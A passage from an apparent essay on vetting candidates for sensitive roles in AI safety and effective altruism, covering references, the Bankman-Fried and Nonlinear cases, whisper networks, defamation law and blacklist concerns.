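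In another experiment, the researchers sent some recommenders daily reports on the person they had recommended and implied that a promotion depended on that person's work. The recommended workers did not detectably try harder. In a third experiment, where pairs wrote slogans for public service announcements, recommended workers performed much better when they worked directly with their own recommender. The most informative recommendations came from good workers who had strong ties to the person they recommended.

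Good performers seem to know things about their acquaintances that a CV leaves out, so it makes sense for an employer filling a sensitive post to ask a strong engineer about a candidate's engineering. It may also make sense to ask a discreet person about a candidate's discretion, but neither experiment tested that. Employers shouldn't count on a candidate behaving well out of loyalty to whoever vouched for them.

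The effects would probably not be the same size in hiring for AI safety work. The jobs in these experiments were short and low-paid, the employer could score the work within hours or days, and neither experiment measured theft or leaks. The men in Kolkata had just done the puzzles, so they knew exactly what the job required. A referee for a security engineer has to predict conduct over years, in situations the candidate may never have faced. Finalists for an AI safety job have also usually passed a work test, so a recommendation adds less. Beaman and Magruder point out that when the job is permanent, a bad recommendation does more harm to the referee's reputation, but the favour is also worth more to the friend.

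People also leave out good candidates when they recommend. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder found in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* that men in a recruitment drive in Malawi recommended few women, although they could name qualified women when asked specifically for them. When a manager asks staff for names, the people they leave out may be just as good as those they recommend.

### The vouch for Sam Bankman-Fried

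The best-documented vouch in effective altruism was for Sam Bankman-Fried, as a possible business partner rather than a job candidate. He co-founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and started the exchange FTX in 2019. Both collapsed in November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in 2024.

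People who had worked with Sam Bankman-Fried had complained about him years earlier. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, four Alameda executives confronted him in April 2018 and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance, and predicted that he would lie for his own gain. He refused to resign, so the executives left, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

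Four people who knew about the discussions told TIME that Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's other co-founder, and several colleagues took their concerns to three prominent figures in effective altruism. One was William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Bankman-Fried sat on the board until 2019. The others were Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. In an email that TIME reviewed, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". None of those who complained said they had reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on this scale, and nobody has accused MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky of criminal conduct.

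On 29 March 2022, MacAskill texted Elon Musk, who was thinking about buying Twitter, and offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. The messages became public as exhibits in Twitter's lawsuit against Musk. Luu, who converted the exhibits into readable text, warns that parts of some conversations are missing and that many press accounts quote them misleadingly.

*Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022) reports that Musk first asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried was worth about $24 billion and could easily contribute between $1 billion and $3 billion, possibly much more. When MacAskill offered to connect them, Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well.

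That answer covers Bankman-Fried's goals. A business partner would also want to know whether he was honest with investors and kept proper accounts, the issues his former colleagues had complained about. MacAskill did disclose a connection by calling him "my collaborator", but he didn't say how close it was. MacAskill had become an unpaid adviser to Bankman-Fried's charitable fund around January 2022, and that year the fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

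The vouch seems to have had little effect. A month later Michael Grimes, a banker at Morgan Stanley, praised Bankman-Fried to Musk even more extravagantly, calling him an "ultra genius". The bank was helping Musk finance the purchase, so it stood to gain if another investor joined. Musk still doubted that Bankman-Fried had $3 billion in cash. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried backed off after the two men spoke by phone, and his name wasn't on the list of investors that Musk filed in May.

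This was an introduction between two wealthy backers. Nobody was hiring Bankman-Fried or giving him access to secrets, and Musk had bankers and lawyers who could look into his finances. A small employer usually has far fewer ways to check a confident vouch.

### What MacAskill and others have said since

MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, writes that he heard about the Alameda dispute only after it had happened. The people who left described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return, and they expected the company to fail. When it prospered, MacAskill concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. The investor most closely involved in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda, and some former staff were trading on FTX. MacAskill showed a draft of this account to several people who had left or cut their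 investment, and they told him it was accurate. One former employee had written privately that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" after the company did so well.

Many people reasoned this way, including professional investors. But Alameda's success was evidence only against the prediction that it would fail. It had little bearing on whether Bankman-Fried misled people, since dishonest firms can make a lot of money for years. A commenter on the post noticed that MacAskill lists only complaints about competence, whereas TIME's sources say Mac Aulay specifically warned him about honesty, and the two accounts still conflict.

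Accounts also conflict over how MacAskill responded. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that he took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. MacAskill said he had not taken sides in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). He said he had contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation was tense but did not think he had meant to intimidate them. He remembered the conversation being about a different issue.

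MacAskill's post cites former staff who went back to dealing with FTX. Another reply argues that their return was weak evidence of what they thought of its founder, because staying close to FTX also meant staying close to its money. A third commenter, Jonas V, had estimated in November 2021 that FTX customers faced a 10 per cent annual risk of losing their funds, through hacks or bad investments rather than fraud. He told someone about several worrying practices, and later found that this person had forgotten most of them. He suspects that such worries may not have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. Anyone who publicly vouches for someone runs the same risk, because people with doubts about that person may stop sharing them with the voucher.

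MacAskill now thinks he was too trusting, especially of people who seemed to belong to effective altruism, and that Bankman-Fried's good qualities created a halo effect. He also thinks knowing how badly FTX was run would have helped more. The company had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. MacAskill had heard only good things about the character of Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, who pleaded guilty to fraud. Better questions about Singh's character would probably have brought more praise, but asking who checked the accounts might have exposed the problem.

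As for the texts, MacAskill says that he only wanted to introduce the two men and let them talk. He could have done that without vouching. Using only what he says he knew at the time, he could have answered Musk like this:

> I've known him for about ten years and I'm an unpaid adviser to his foundation. He seems serious about giving his money away. I haven't seen how he runs his companies. Several people left one of them in 2018 and told me he was reckless, though the company has done very well since. I'd talk to the people who left before going into business with him.

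This would have taken a minute longer to type. Musk could still have taken the call, and he would have known whom to ask.

### Kim Philby and family acquaintance

MacAskill had at least known Bankman-Fried personally for years. When Kim Philby joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1940, one of the people who vouched for him mainly knew his father.

Soviet intelligence had recruited Philby in 1934. His friend Guy Burgess, who already worked for MI6 and was also a Soviet agent, helped him join. MI5, the domestic security service, searched its files and found nothing against Philby. Valentine Vivian, a senior MI6 officer who had known Philby's father in India, later said that when asked about Philby, he had replied that he knew his people. In a widely told story, Vivian asked the father over lunch whether Kim had been a communist at Cambridge, and the father dismissed it as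 schoolboy nonsense. By 1944 Philby was running the MI6 section that worked against the Soviet Union. He fled to Moscow in 1963.

Vivian's vouch was probably sincere but nearly worthless, because knowing a man's family is very little evidence of whom he secretly works for. Asking Vivian how he knew Philby would have exposed this weakness, but questioning Burgess that way would not have worked, because he had every reason to hide his interest in the appointment. An employer needs evidence from other sources to guard against a dishonest referee. Some was available in Philby's case, since he had married an Austrian communist in 1934.

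### Writing a vouch

The old colleague who called a finalist careful and discreet, and added, "I'd trust them with anything we had," gave the hiring manager nothing to check. The colleague could have written this instead:

> We shared an office from March 2024 to February 2025 and worked on two evaluations together. We're still friends and I'd be glad to see them get the job, but I don't gain anything else from it. They're one of the two best people I've worked with on test infrastructure, though I never saw them manage anyone. They once found a bug that had been making our results look better than they were, and they told our manager the same day, even though it meant redoing a month of their own work. They also had a partner's unreleased results for about three months, and when a friend of ours asked about the results directly, I saw them refuse to answer. I don't know how they'd handle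 anything more sensitive. I'd think again if the partner's team told you something had leaked, because they'd know better than I would.

The colleague starts with how they know the candidate and what they stand to gain, so the manager can weigh the rest of the reference accordingly. Interests worth declaring include a referral bonus, a shared grant, a past or present romance, and a wish to work with the hiring team. Having an interest doesn't disqualify a referee, since the people who know a candidate best usually have one.

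Skill, honesty and discretion get separate paragraphs because people easily infer one from another. A brilliant engineer may be a gossip, and someone who keeps confidences may also be good at hiding their own mistakes. A referee who has no example of one of the three should say that they don't know, which is more useful than inferring it from a good overall impression.

The last paragraph gives the manager something to check and makes it easier for the colleague to admit a mistake later. If the colleague learns something after the hire that would have changed their answer, they should tell the manager, who may still be relying on that answer when deciding whether to give the candidate more access. Saying whether the manager may pass the reference on also helps, because a forwarded vouch can still be in use after the facts behind it have changed.

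A careful vouch can hurt the candidate, because it may read as lukewarm when other referees call everybody exceptional. The referee can guard against this by giving a comparison, such as "one of the two best", or by adding, "This is about as strong a reference as I ever give," if that's true.

### Declining without sending a signal

A referee who has nothing useful to say, or isn't free to say it, can reasonably decline, but a manager will read meaning into the refusal if the referee normally agrees. Suppose 1 candidate in 10 has a serious problem, and a referee declines for 90 per cent of those candidates and, because of a lack of time, for 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, the referee declines for 90 with a problem and 90 without. A manager who knows these rates would take a refusal to mean a one in two chance of a problem.

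The way to avoid this is to have a rule that doesn't depend on the candidate, and to apply it to people one admires:

> I only give references when the candidate has asked me to, so I can't help here. I give the same answer about everyone, including people I'd gladly hire.

The referee should use these words only if they are true. Adding "call me if you want to know more" or "I'd rather not put this in writing" reveals that the referee is holding something back.

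When a referee can't honestly support a candidate who asks for a reference, it is kinder to say so directly. The referee might say, "I could only speak about your coding, and they'll want to know about the confidential work, so ask someone who saw that," which lets the candidate choose someone else. A referee who knows of a real danger faces a harder choice, since staying silent protects the referee but leaves the next employer uninformed. If the referee does warn the employer privately, the employer needs to test that warning like any other.

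### The law on speaking

A false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation can be defamatory, even in a private message to one person. Truth is a defence. Referees usually have qualified privilege, which protects honest mistakes in what they tell someone with a legitimate interest in the information, such as a hiring manager. In most US states, a referee can lose this protection by lying, by not caring whether a statement is true, or by repeating it to people who have no need to know.

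California's Civil Code expressly protects job references that a current or former employer gives on request, if they are based on credible evidence and the employer acts without malice. It also allows the employer to say, when asked, whether it would rehire the person. A friend or former teammate who offers an opinion unprompted is less clearly protected. Referees are generally safer giving the facts behind a judgement, because calling someone "dishonest" without explanation can imply damaging facts that the referee can't prove.

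Section 1050 of the California Labor Code makes it a crime for an employer to use misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting work. The employee can also sue for three times their losses. Under a related section, an employer may truthfully explain on request why someone left. If the employer volunteers the explanation, or adds a mark or sign that conveys something different from the words, a court can treat that as initial evidence of a violation. A former employer in San Francisco should therefore be very careful about calling other employers with unsolicited warnings.

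In England, a person suing for defamation must show serious harm to their reputation, and qualified privilege protects honest references there too. But the subject of a reference can sue for carelessness. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), an insurance salesman lost the chance of another job after his former company sent a reference describing him as a man of little or no integrity. The trial judge found that the company's staff had honestly believed this but had been negligent in reaching that view. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer owes the subject of a reference a duty to take reasonable care in preparing it.

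English courts have since required employers' references to be true, accurate and fair. Most UK employers don't have to give a reference, though those in some regulated industries do. *Spring* was about a former employer, and it is less clear how far the duty extends to an ex-colleague giving a private opinion. Honest belief is a weaker protection in England than many referees probably assume, so it is sensible to check one's notes before answering.

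Praise can also create liability. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a student alleged that a vice-principal had sexually assaulted her. Officials at his former school districts had written warm letters for him. According to her complaint, they knew of earlier accusations of sexual misconduct and left them out, and one letter recommended him for almost any administrative post. The California Supreme Court held that referees must not misrepresent someone's character or qualifications when this creates a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. It counted misleading half-truths as misrepresentations.

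That rule usually wouldn't cover a stolen model or a leaked policy draft, because the harm isn't physical injury. An employer that relied on praise the referee knew to be false might still sue for fraud. In *Randi W.*, the court allowed former employers to disclose all the relevant facts or to say nothing beyond basic details such as dates of employment. They could not recommend the man without reservation and leave out the accusations.

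## Weighing a rumor or a private warning

A former colleague who is afraid of a candidate, or of a lawsuit, may decline to give a reference and then tell a friend why. If the friend knows the hiring manager, the story may reach the manager with the names and most of the details missing. The manager then has to decide how much weight to give it, often without being free to ask anyone about it.

### What whisper networks do well and badly

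Many people who have had a bad experience with someone would never file a complaint. They may depend on that person for a visa or their next job, or just want to forget about it. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism takes reports about harmful behaviour in the effective altruism movement. Its *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lists common requests from people who contact the team. Some don't want even the rest of the team to know who they are, and some want no action unless somebody else complains too. Such people can still use a whisper network because it requires so little of them. It is also quick, and it can carry warnings about conduct that is unpleasant but breaks no rule.

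People share these warnings with their friends, so newcomers tend not to hear them. An intern who has just moved to a new city to work for someone has the most to lose from not knowing that person's history, and is the least likely to hear it. The person the warning is about usually doesn't hear it either, so they can't correct it.

Rumors also lose detail as they spread, which can make the conduct sound worse than it was. In an account of its casework, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2022) describes a grantmaker who had heard only very vague reports of misconduct by someone in their field. The team found the person who had first raised the concern and learned that it was less serious than the rumor suggested. With permission, the team told the grantmaker what had happened. Without that information, the grantmaker might have turned down a good application.

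### Experiments on gossip

Gossip can make people treat each other better, at least in laboratory games. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (2014), Feinberg, Willer and Schultz had 216 people play several rounds of a game in which each player could put money into a common pot or keep it. Players changed groups between rounds and could send a note about a former partner to that partner's next group. In one version, the new group could also exclude a player. Players readily warned each other about selfish partners, and groups used the warnings to decide whom to exclude. Excluded players later contributed about as much as players who had not been excluded.

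Conditions in the game were much more favorable to gossip than they are in hiring. Players had seen exactly what their partners contributed, and they gained little by lying. Excluded players also knew they had been left out and could guess why, whereas a candidate who gets a polite rejection email doesn't know there is anything to put right.

Gossip can influence people even when it gives them no new information. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007), Sommerfeld and colleagues had 14 groups of nine students decide whether to give money to one another. Some of the time, players could see both another player's record and gossip about that record, and the gossip still influenced them. Similarly, a manager who has read a candidate's work test and then hears that the candidate is "sloppy" may well mark the test down.

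A year later the same laboratory ran a study with 11 groups of 12 students. Players who received several comments about someone were better at directing their money to generous people, and a false comment did little damage if most of the others were true. This suggests that hearing from several people helps a manager, provided they aren't all repeating one person.

People are bad at noticing when several reports come from the same source. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave participants several reports that agreed with each other. Some participants got reports based on separate original sources, and others got reports that all relied on the same one. Both groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even when participants had just said that separate sources would be more believable.

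The classic work on lost detail is Allport and Postman's *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). In its experiments, one person described a picture to someone who hadn't seen it, that person described it to the next, and so on. After five or six retellings, about 70 per cent of the details were gone. The listeners just passed on what they had heard, whereas a manager can ask questions.

### Counting one story once

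Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 per cent of candidates have done what a warning alleges, and that a warning is five times as likely when the charge is true as when it is false. The odds that the charge is true start at 2 to 98, and each independent warning multiplies them by five. Three independent warnings raise the odds to 250 to 98, or a 72 per cent chance.

If the three people are all repeating one account, the manager should multiply by five only once. The odds are then about 0.10, or a chance of about 9 per cent.

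| What the manager has heard | Chance that the charge is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| One account, from one person or repeated by three | 9% |
| Two independent accounts | 34% |
| Three independent accounts | 72% |

The three conversations could sound identical in both cases, so the manager has to ask each person how they know.

Real accounts often fall somewhere in between. Two people mistreated by the same supervisor may find each other and compare notes. If they come to share an interpretation, the second account adds less evidence than it would have before they talked, though comparing notes doesn't make either account false.

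A lack of warnings is also evidence. Suppose that 25 per cent of the people who know a guilty candidate would give a warning, and 5 per cent of the people who know an innocent candidate would do so. Each person who knows the candidate well and gives no warning multiplies the odds that the charge is true by 75 ÷ 95, or about 0.79. If the manager asks ten such people and three independently warn against the candidate, the chance that the charge is true is about 33 per cent, compared with 72 per cent if the manager counts only the warnings. A manager who keeps asking until somebody objects, and remembers only the objections, can make almost any candidate look dangerous.

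### Testing a warning

Suppose a friend writes to a hiring manager about a finalist: "Be careful. Everyone from that lab says they bullied an intern." Before asking for details, the manager should ask whether the friend will allow the warning to be shared with the rest of the panel or raised with the candidate. The community health team encourages people to ask about confidentiality before they share anything sensitive, and attributes some of its past mistakes to not having discussed it explicitly.

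The manager can then ask what the friend saw. Suppose the friend saw nothing and heard the story from three people, who all heard it from someone who shared an office with the intern. The friend's "everyone" is then a single witness. The manager can ask the friend to find out whether the officemate is willing to talk, which is kinder than an unexpected phone call and less likely to frighten them off.

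If the witness agrees, the manager needs to know what the candidate said or did, when and how often, and who else was present. Another person could confirm "They told the intern in two group meetings that the work was worthless," but not "toxic." The manager should also look for records, such as messages, a written complaint or a contract. Many disputes about pay or credit for work leave records, and the people involved often still have them.

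It's also worth asking how often the source gives warnings. As with praise, one from a person who rarely gives them means more.

Some warnings don't matter for the job even if they are true. Bullying an intern matters a great deal if the candidate will supervise people, and somewhat less if they will work alone. An unhappy relationship or an unpopular opinion about AI policy usually doesn't matter. The community health team made a similar distinction in 2022. When it had concerns it couldn't discuss openly, it sometimes recommended against people for roles such as community organising, but usually not for research or writing.

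If the warning still looks serious and relevant, the candidate should have a chance to answer it before the manager decides. With the witness's permission, the manager might write:

> Someone has raised a concern about how you treated an intern at your last lab. They say that in spring 2025 you told the intern in two group meetings that their work was worthless. I can't tell you who spoke to me, and I'd ask you not to try to find out. I haven't made up my mind. Could we talk this week? Please tell me if there are messages I should see or people who were there.

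A vaguer message, such as "We've heard concerns about your management style", would only invite a vague denial. The candidate may confirm the facts and explain them, which is probably more common than flatly contradicting them. The Centre for Effective Altruism writes that when its team hears both sides, the two people typically agree about the basics but stress different parts, and that sometimes the team's understanding changes a lot. The team summarised all 19 cases of interpersonal harm it handled in about a year. In at least three, including the grantmaker's, the conduct looked less serious after the team made inquiries. In another, written correspondence appeared to confirm a report of threats and physical danger. These are the team's own judgements about a small number of cases, but they suggest that asking can change a decision in either direction.

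The manager should then write down the actual reason for the decision in a form that somebody else could examine, such as "Two people who were in the meetings described the same remarks, the candidate confirmed making them, and this post involves supervising three interns." Writing "Not a culture fit" instead would hide the warning from everyone, including a later manager who might learn that it was false. How long to keep the note and who may see it are separate questions.

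### The Nonlinear dispute

In early 2023, two leaders of Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported effective altruism and AI safety projects, asked to spend a week at the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in those fields. Ben Pace, who ran admissions there, describes what followed in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, published that September.

Pace contacted referees listed by one of the two, Kat Woods, who gave positive or strongly positive accounts. Someone else then told him they knew former employees who felt taken advantage of over matters such as pay but feared retaliation if they came forward. Pace found this hard to picture in detail. He let the visit go ahead because anyone could abuse a system in which vague anonymous descriptions were enough for a ban, but he told Woods that the concern weighed on his mind.

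On the first day of the visit, another person told Pace that they knew two employees who had had terrible experiences, and that Nonlinear had failed to pay what it promised. By his count, only two employees had ever lived and travelled with the founders, so both warnings probably went back to the same pair. The second warning was also partly wrong, since Pace later concluded that the pay had been very low but that Nonlinear had mostly paid what it promised. Still, the warnings led him to two people with serious complaints, which the listed references had not done.

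He then spent 100 to 200 hours investigating and spoke to 10 to 15 people who had dealt with Nonlinear. He concluded that the two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, had worked for very little pay, had been isolated by constant travel, and had good reason to fear retaliation if they spoke. Woods had told him that Alice was untrustworthy but that Chloe was "fine", so it mattered to him that Chloe described many of the same problems. He warned readers that much of his information came from looking for negative information. He also said he would pay each woman $5,000 after publication for her time and courage, but such a payment makes it harder for a source to back away from a story.

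Nonlinear published its reply in December 2023, with an appendix of about 200 pages. It pointed out that the complaints came mostly from two of its 21 employees, and it disputed each complaint in turn. Three of the disagreements show how much can depend on a few missing details.

| Subject | Pace's post | Nonlinear's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 a month, with living costs covered | The same $1,000, in a package worth about $70,000 a year that Chloe accepted in a written contract |
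| An errand abroad | Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | Woods asked for antibiotics and ADHD medicine from a pharmacy |
| Retaliation | Woods and her co-founder Emerson Spartz intimidated both employees into silence | Woods warned Alice that she would answer damaging falsehoods with the truth, which would end Alice's career |

The two sides largely agree on the monthly payment but disagree about how to describe the rest of the package. To judge the claim about the errand, a reader would need to know which medicine it was, who had a prescription and what the law was in each country. On retaliation, Nonlinear accepts that Woods gave a warning of roughly that kind, so the dispute is about whether Alice had been telling the truth. Nonlinear also says that Alice had accused many earlier employers and acquaintances of abuse. If so, her accounts would deserve less weight,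 but outsiders can't check this because Nonlinear withheld the specifics.

Much of the later criticism was about timing. In *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, Pace confirms that he told Nonlinear about the planned post only on the Friday before he published it. He sent the founders a list of concerns, talked to them for about three hours and included a summary of their answers in the post, which Spartz had called a "Good summary!" The founders asked for another week to gather evidence, but Pace and his colleagues refused. Nonlinear then threatened to sue for libel. In *Places I think people messed up and where improvement is needed*, a defender of the post called the threat an attempt at intimidation.

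Pace says that his sources were very afraid, and that he would not have got their evidence without promising not to alert Nonlinear. In a comment under his follow-up post, *Notes on an Investigation*, he accepts that the process was biased against Nonlinear. He says that this would normally be unfair, but that a credible threat of retaliation justified it. He also argues that people should be especially strict about silencing, because it stops them from learning about anything else that is wrong. The complaints about Alameda in 2018 lend some support to that argument, since they never reached most of the people who later trusted its founder.

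Fear of retaliation is a good reason to collect evidence before approaching the accused, but a weaker reason to refuse them a week to respond once they know about the accusations. The sources might have come under pressure during that week, but Nonlinear was offering contracts, messages and bank records, and most of the disputed events happened in a household of five people. Three of the five saw the full list of allegations only days before everybody else. A reader quoted in *When might we see a more detailed response from Nonlinear?* replies that Pace had already reported the founders' denial of one much-discussed charge, that nobody would fetch Alice vegan food when she was ill. Pace did report the denial, but a denial is much less useful to readers than the evidence for it.

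After Nonlinear replied, Pace said he was looking into the two or three claims that most contradicted his post. It remains disputed how isolated the two employees were, whether their fear was justified, and which side misled the other about money. A manager deciding about anyone involved would do best to rely on documents and on facts that both sides accept.

### Protecting a source and hearing the accused

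The same conflict between protecting sources and hearing the accused comes up throughout the community health team's work. The team acknowledges in its policy that the more confidentiality a source wants, the fewer steps it can take. In some cases it can do little or nothing without investigating further, or without the accused person realising who probably spoke. It may ask the source to allow more, but says it will respect a refusal.

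The exceptions are narrow. If several people report the same situation, the team may use the accounts of those who are willing to share. It may also act against a source's wishes when somebody is in serious danger, and it says it did so once between 2015 and August 2024. Legal duties can also require disclosure, particularly when a complaint concerns staff or volunteers of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the centre when the team wrote the policy.

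A hiring manager's options shrink in much the same way.

| What the source allows | What the manager can still do |
|---|---|
| "Tell them what I said" | Put the whole account to the candidate and look for witnesses |
| "Tell them the type of concern, but not who raised it" | Ask the candidate a general question and look for records |
| "Don't let them know that anyone spoke" | Ask every finalist and referee the same question about the subject |
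| "Don't do anything" | Ask again if somebody else raises the same concern |

In its 2022 account, which doesn't fully reflect current practice, the centre illustrates the problem with "Steve", a composite of several real people. A former partner found him intimidating during an argument. People in a city where he used to live described him as pushy, and one said he had pressured them to let him stay in their home. None of them wanted him to know they had spoken. The team turned down his application to attend a conference because of several concerns, and told him it couldn't say what they were.

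The centre admits that this is unfair to Steve if the concerns are false or exaggerated. Some universities would break confidentiality in such a case to protect everyone else. The team refuses because people would then stop reporting problems, so it might deal with one case and never hear about the next five. This is plausible but would be hard to measure.

Pace dislikes the arrangement for a different reason. He writes that it isn't much of a justice system if people often don't know the accusations against them or why they are being punished. Chana, a manager on the team, replied in *Notes on an Investigation* that the team doesn't see pursuing justice as its mission. She added that the team won't take some steps unless it has permission to ask for the other person's side.

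The team can also tolerate uncertainty more easily than an employer can. After keeping Steve away from a conference, it listens for further reports and may revisit the decision. An employer that rejects him denies him a salary and will probably never reconsider him, so it needs better evidence before it acts.

The policy took effect on 11 August 2024, and the published version was unchanged at the end of June 2026. In their annual review, *Building Sustainable Momentum*, the centre's chief executive and chief of staff wrote that the centre was still part of Effective Ventures but aimed to become independent in early to mid-2026 (Zach and Oscar, 2026). Some of the policy's rules depend on that relationship, so anyone about to report something sensitive should first ask who might now see it.

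As of late November 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* page lists Julia Wise as the community health lead. Catherine Low, Charlotte Darnell and Jonathan Mannhart also take reports. Mannhart previously built the community health framework for a series of AI safety bootcamps, so the team now has some direct experience of that field. In 2023 the team was considering whether to investigate concerns about people in AI safety, according to the Centre's *Community Health & Special Projects* update. It acknowledged that it would have fewer ways to act there, because it can keep people out of its own conferences but not out of an AI company.

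A commenter on that update worried that someone who had accidentally made another person uncomfortable at an event might later lose a grant because of it, since some members of the team also advised a fund on grants. The problem applies to employers too, because the team mostly hears about people when something has gone wrong. A manager who asks the team about a candidate should remember that it has probably never heard about the times the candidate behaved well.

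### When the manager can neither disclose nor check a warning

If the source won't allow any disclosure, knows of no other witness and can't point to any record, the manager can ask whether they would accept a general question to the candidate after the reference calls. The manager can also ask whether they would speak to someone they trust outside the hiring team. People who refuse at first may agree once they know exactly what the candidate would hear.

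If they still refuse, the warning should rarely decide the outcome. On the invented rates above, it raises the chance of a problem from 2 to 9 per cent, and that assumes such a warning is five times as likely when there is a problem as when there isn't. An employer that regularly rejects people on this basis lets anyone with a grudge veto an applicant by sending one message.

The manager can still reduce the harm if the warning is true, using precautions that would be sensible for any new hire. If the warning is about bullying, the team can give every new supervisor's staff a second person to go to, and ask those staff how things are going after one month and again after three. If it is about leaking, the team can grant access in stages, which limits what the new hire could leak while the team gets to know them. These precautions don't reveal the source, and they do almost no harm to a sound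 candidate.

The warning is hard to forget while judging the candidate. If the team is big enough, the person who heard it can help design the precautions and leave the scoring to colleagues who didn't hear it. In a team of three this may be impossible, and the manager should at least write down their assessment of the work test and interviews before rereading the warning.

An allegation of violence or sexual assault is different, because even a small chance that it is true may mean other staff are in danger. The manager should take it to whoever is responsible for staff safety, or to a lawyer, and tell the source beforehand that some things can't stay secret. If the employer then decides it can't hire the candidate without an answer to the allegation, it should tell the candidate that a serious concern exists, even if it can say little more. The community health team treated Steve in roughly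 this way. It is unfair to someone who may be innocent, but at least they know there is something to ask about.

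## Keeping and sharing records without creating a blacklist

A manager who rejects a candidate over a warning usually keeps a note of the reason. The note may help if the candidate applies again or if somebody else reports the same conduct. It can also keep the candidate out of work long after everyone has forgotten who gave the warning, especially if the manager passes it to friends at other organisations. But employers in a small field can shut people out even when nobody writes anything down.

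### Exclusion without a list

Suppose a sound candidate applies to three employers, each of which asks one acquaintance about the candidate and rejects anyone who gets a bad report. If the employers ask three different people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly giving a bad report, the chance that all three reject the candidate for this reason is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If they all ask the same well-connected person, who gives each of them the same report, the chance rises to 1 in 20.

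Each manager in this example made one call to somebody they trusted, without knowing about the other two, and none of them intended to blacklist anyone. The candidate sees three separate rejections and may reasonably conclude that they aren't good enough for the field.

Something similar may happen with grants in effective altruism. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, who turned down a part-time grantmaking job, writes that grantmakers have sometimes asked for their opinion of applicants. The commenter expects this to favour friends of friends.

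A person who gets several calls about the same candidate can answer the first and suggest other referees to later callers. They shouldn't explain why, since that would reveal the candidate's other applications. Employers can also decide never to reject a candidate based only on the opinion of one referee whom the whole field consults.

### The blacklist allegation in effective altruism

The post itself, from February 2023, makes the stronger allegation that some EA groups and organisations keep blacklists, more often in the San Francisco Bay Area than elsewhere. Its anonymous author, who worked for an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, wrote that some people had supposedly heard that organisers blacklisted them for being "epistemically weak" or not "truth-seeking" enough, which roughly means reasoning badly or caring too little about what is true. When the author asked people who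 used these labels to explain them, about half the time they couldn't, so the author suspects that the labels hide plain dislike.

The author admits that the allegation is difficult to prove, because an organisation with a blacklist would deny having one and might add anyone who asked about it. The post offers little other evidence. A grantmaker told a friend of the author who had applied for a scholarship that they weren't "truth-seeking enough", but the grantmaker gave that reason openly. The author removed another anecdote on request, and a commenter objected that it had relied on an unrelated person's guess.

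The post also claimed that Open Philanthropy had rescued a 2022 conference called Future Forum from debt after the event. The lead organiser replied that funders had approved all three grants before the conference opened on 4 August, the last on 18 July. The head of an organisation that helped run the event confirmed this, and the author retracted the claim.

That mistake is a reason for caution about the blacklist allegation, because the author relied on second-hand accounts for both claims, but it doesn't make the allegation false. The funding claim was easier to correct because it was about a specific event, so the people with the grant emails could answer it. When an allegation is against "some" groups, no particular group has a specific claim to answer.

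People in the discussion also meant different things by "blacklist". The author, who had never seen one, described it as a list of people excluded for no reason or a very weak reason. A commenter thought blacklists were usually for assault or people who were a danger to the community. If a blacklist is any record that keeps named people out without notice or appeal, a secret list of dangerous people would count, even if everyone on it deserved to be there.

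Other commenters pointed out that readers can't tell how many people are behind several anonymous accounts. One recalled a troll who had used multiple accounts and invented experts to discredit AI safety. Five anonymous allegations may come from one person, so readers should count them as carefully as a manager counts repeated warnings about a candidate.

In a discussion of *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a commenter from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote that it doesn't consider applicants' forum history at all when hiring. Staff later explained that applicants had sometimes been able to submit a forum post as a writing sample, and that a good post might lead to an invitation to apply. Otherwise, the organisation relies mainly on test tasks. This is one employer's description of itself, so it is evidence that not every employer in the field punishes people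 for what they post, but it isn't evidence about any other organisation. Another commenter, who had criticised 11 organisations, thought that doing so had been good for them overall.

As some evidence on the other side, a commenter mentioned PELTIV, a proposal for scoring conference applicants that reportedly gave low scores to people working on global poverty or climate change. The organisers scrapped it, but people who had heard of it had some reason to wonder whether anyone else was scoring them. Reputation probably affects some decisions in the field, as it does in most fields, but it is not known whether anybody keeps a secret list.

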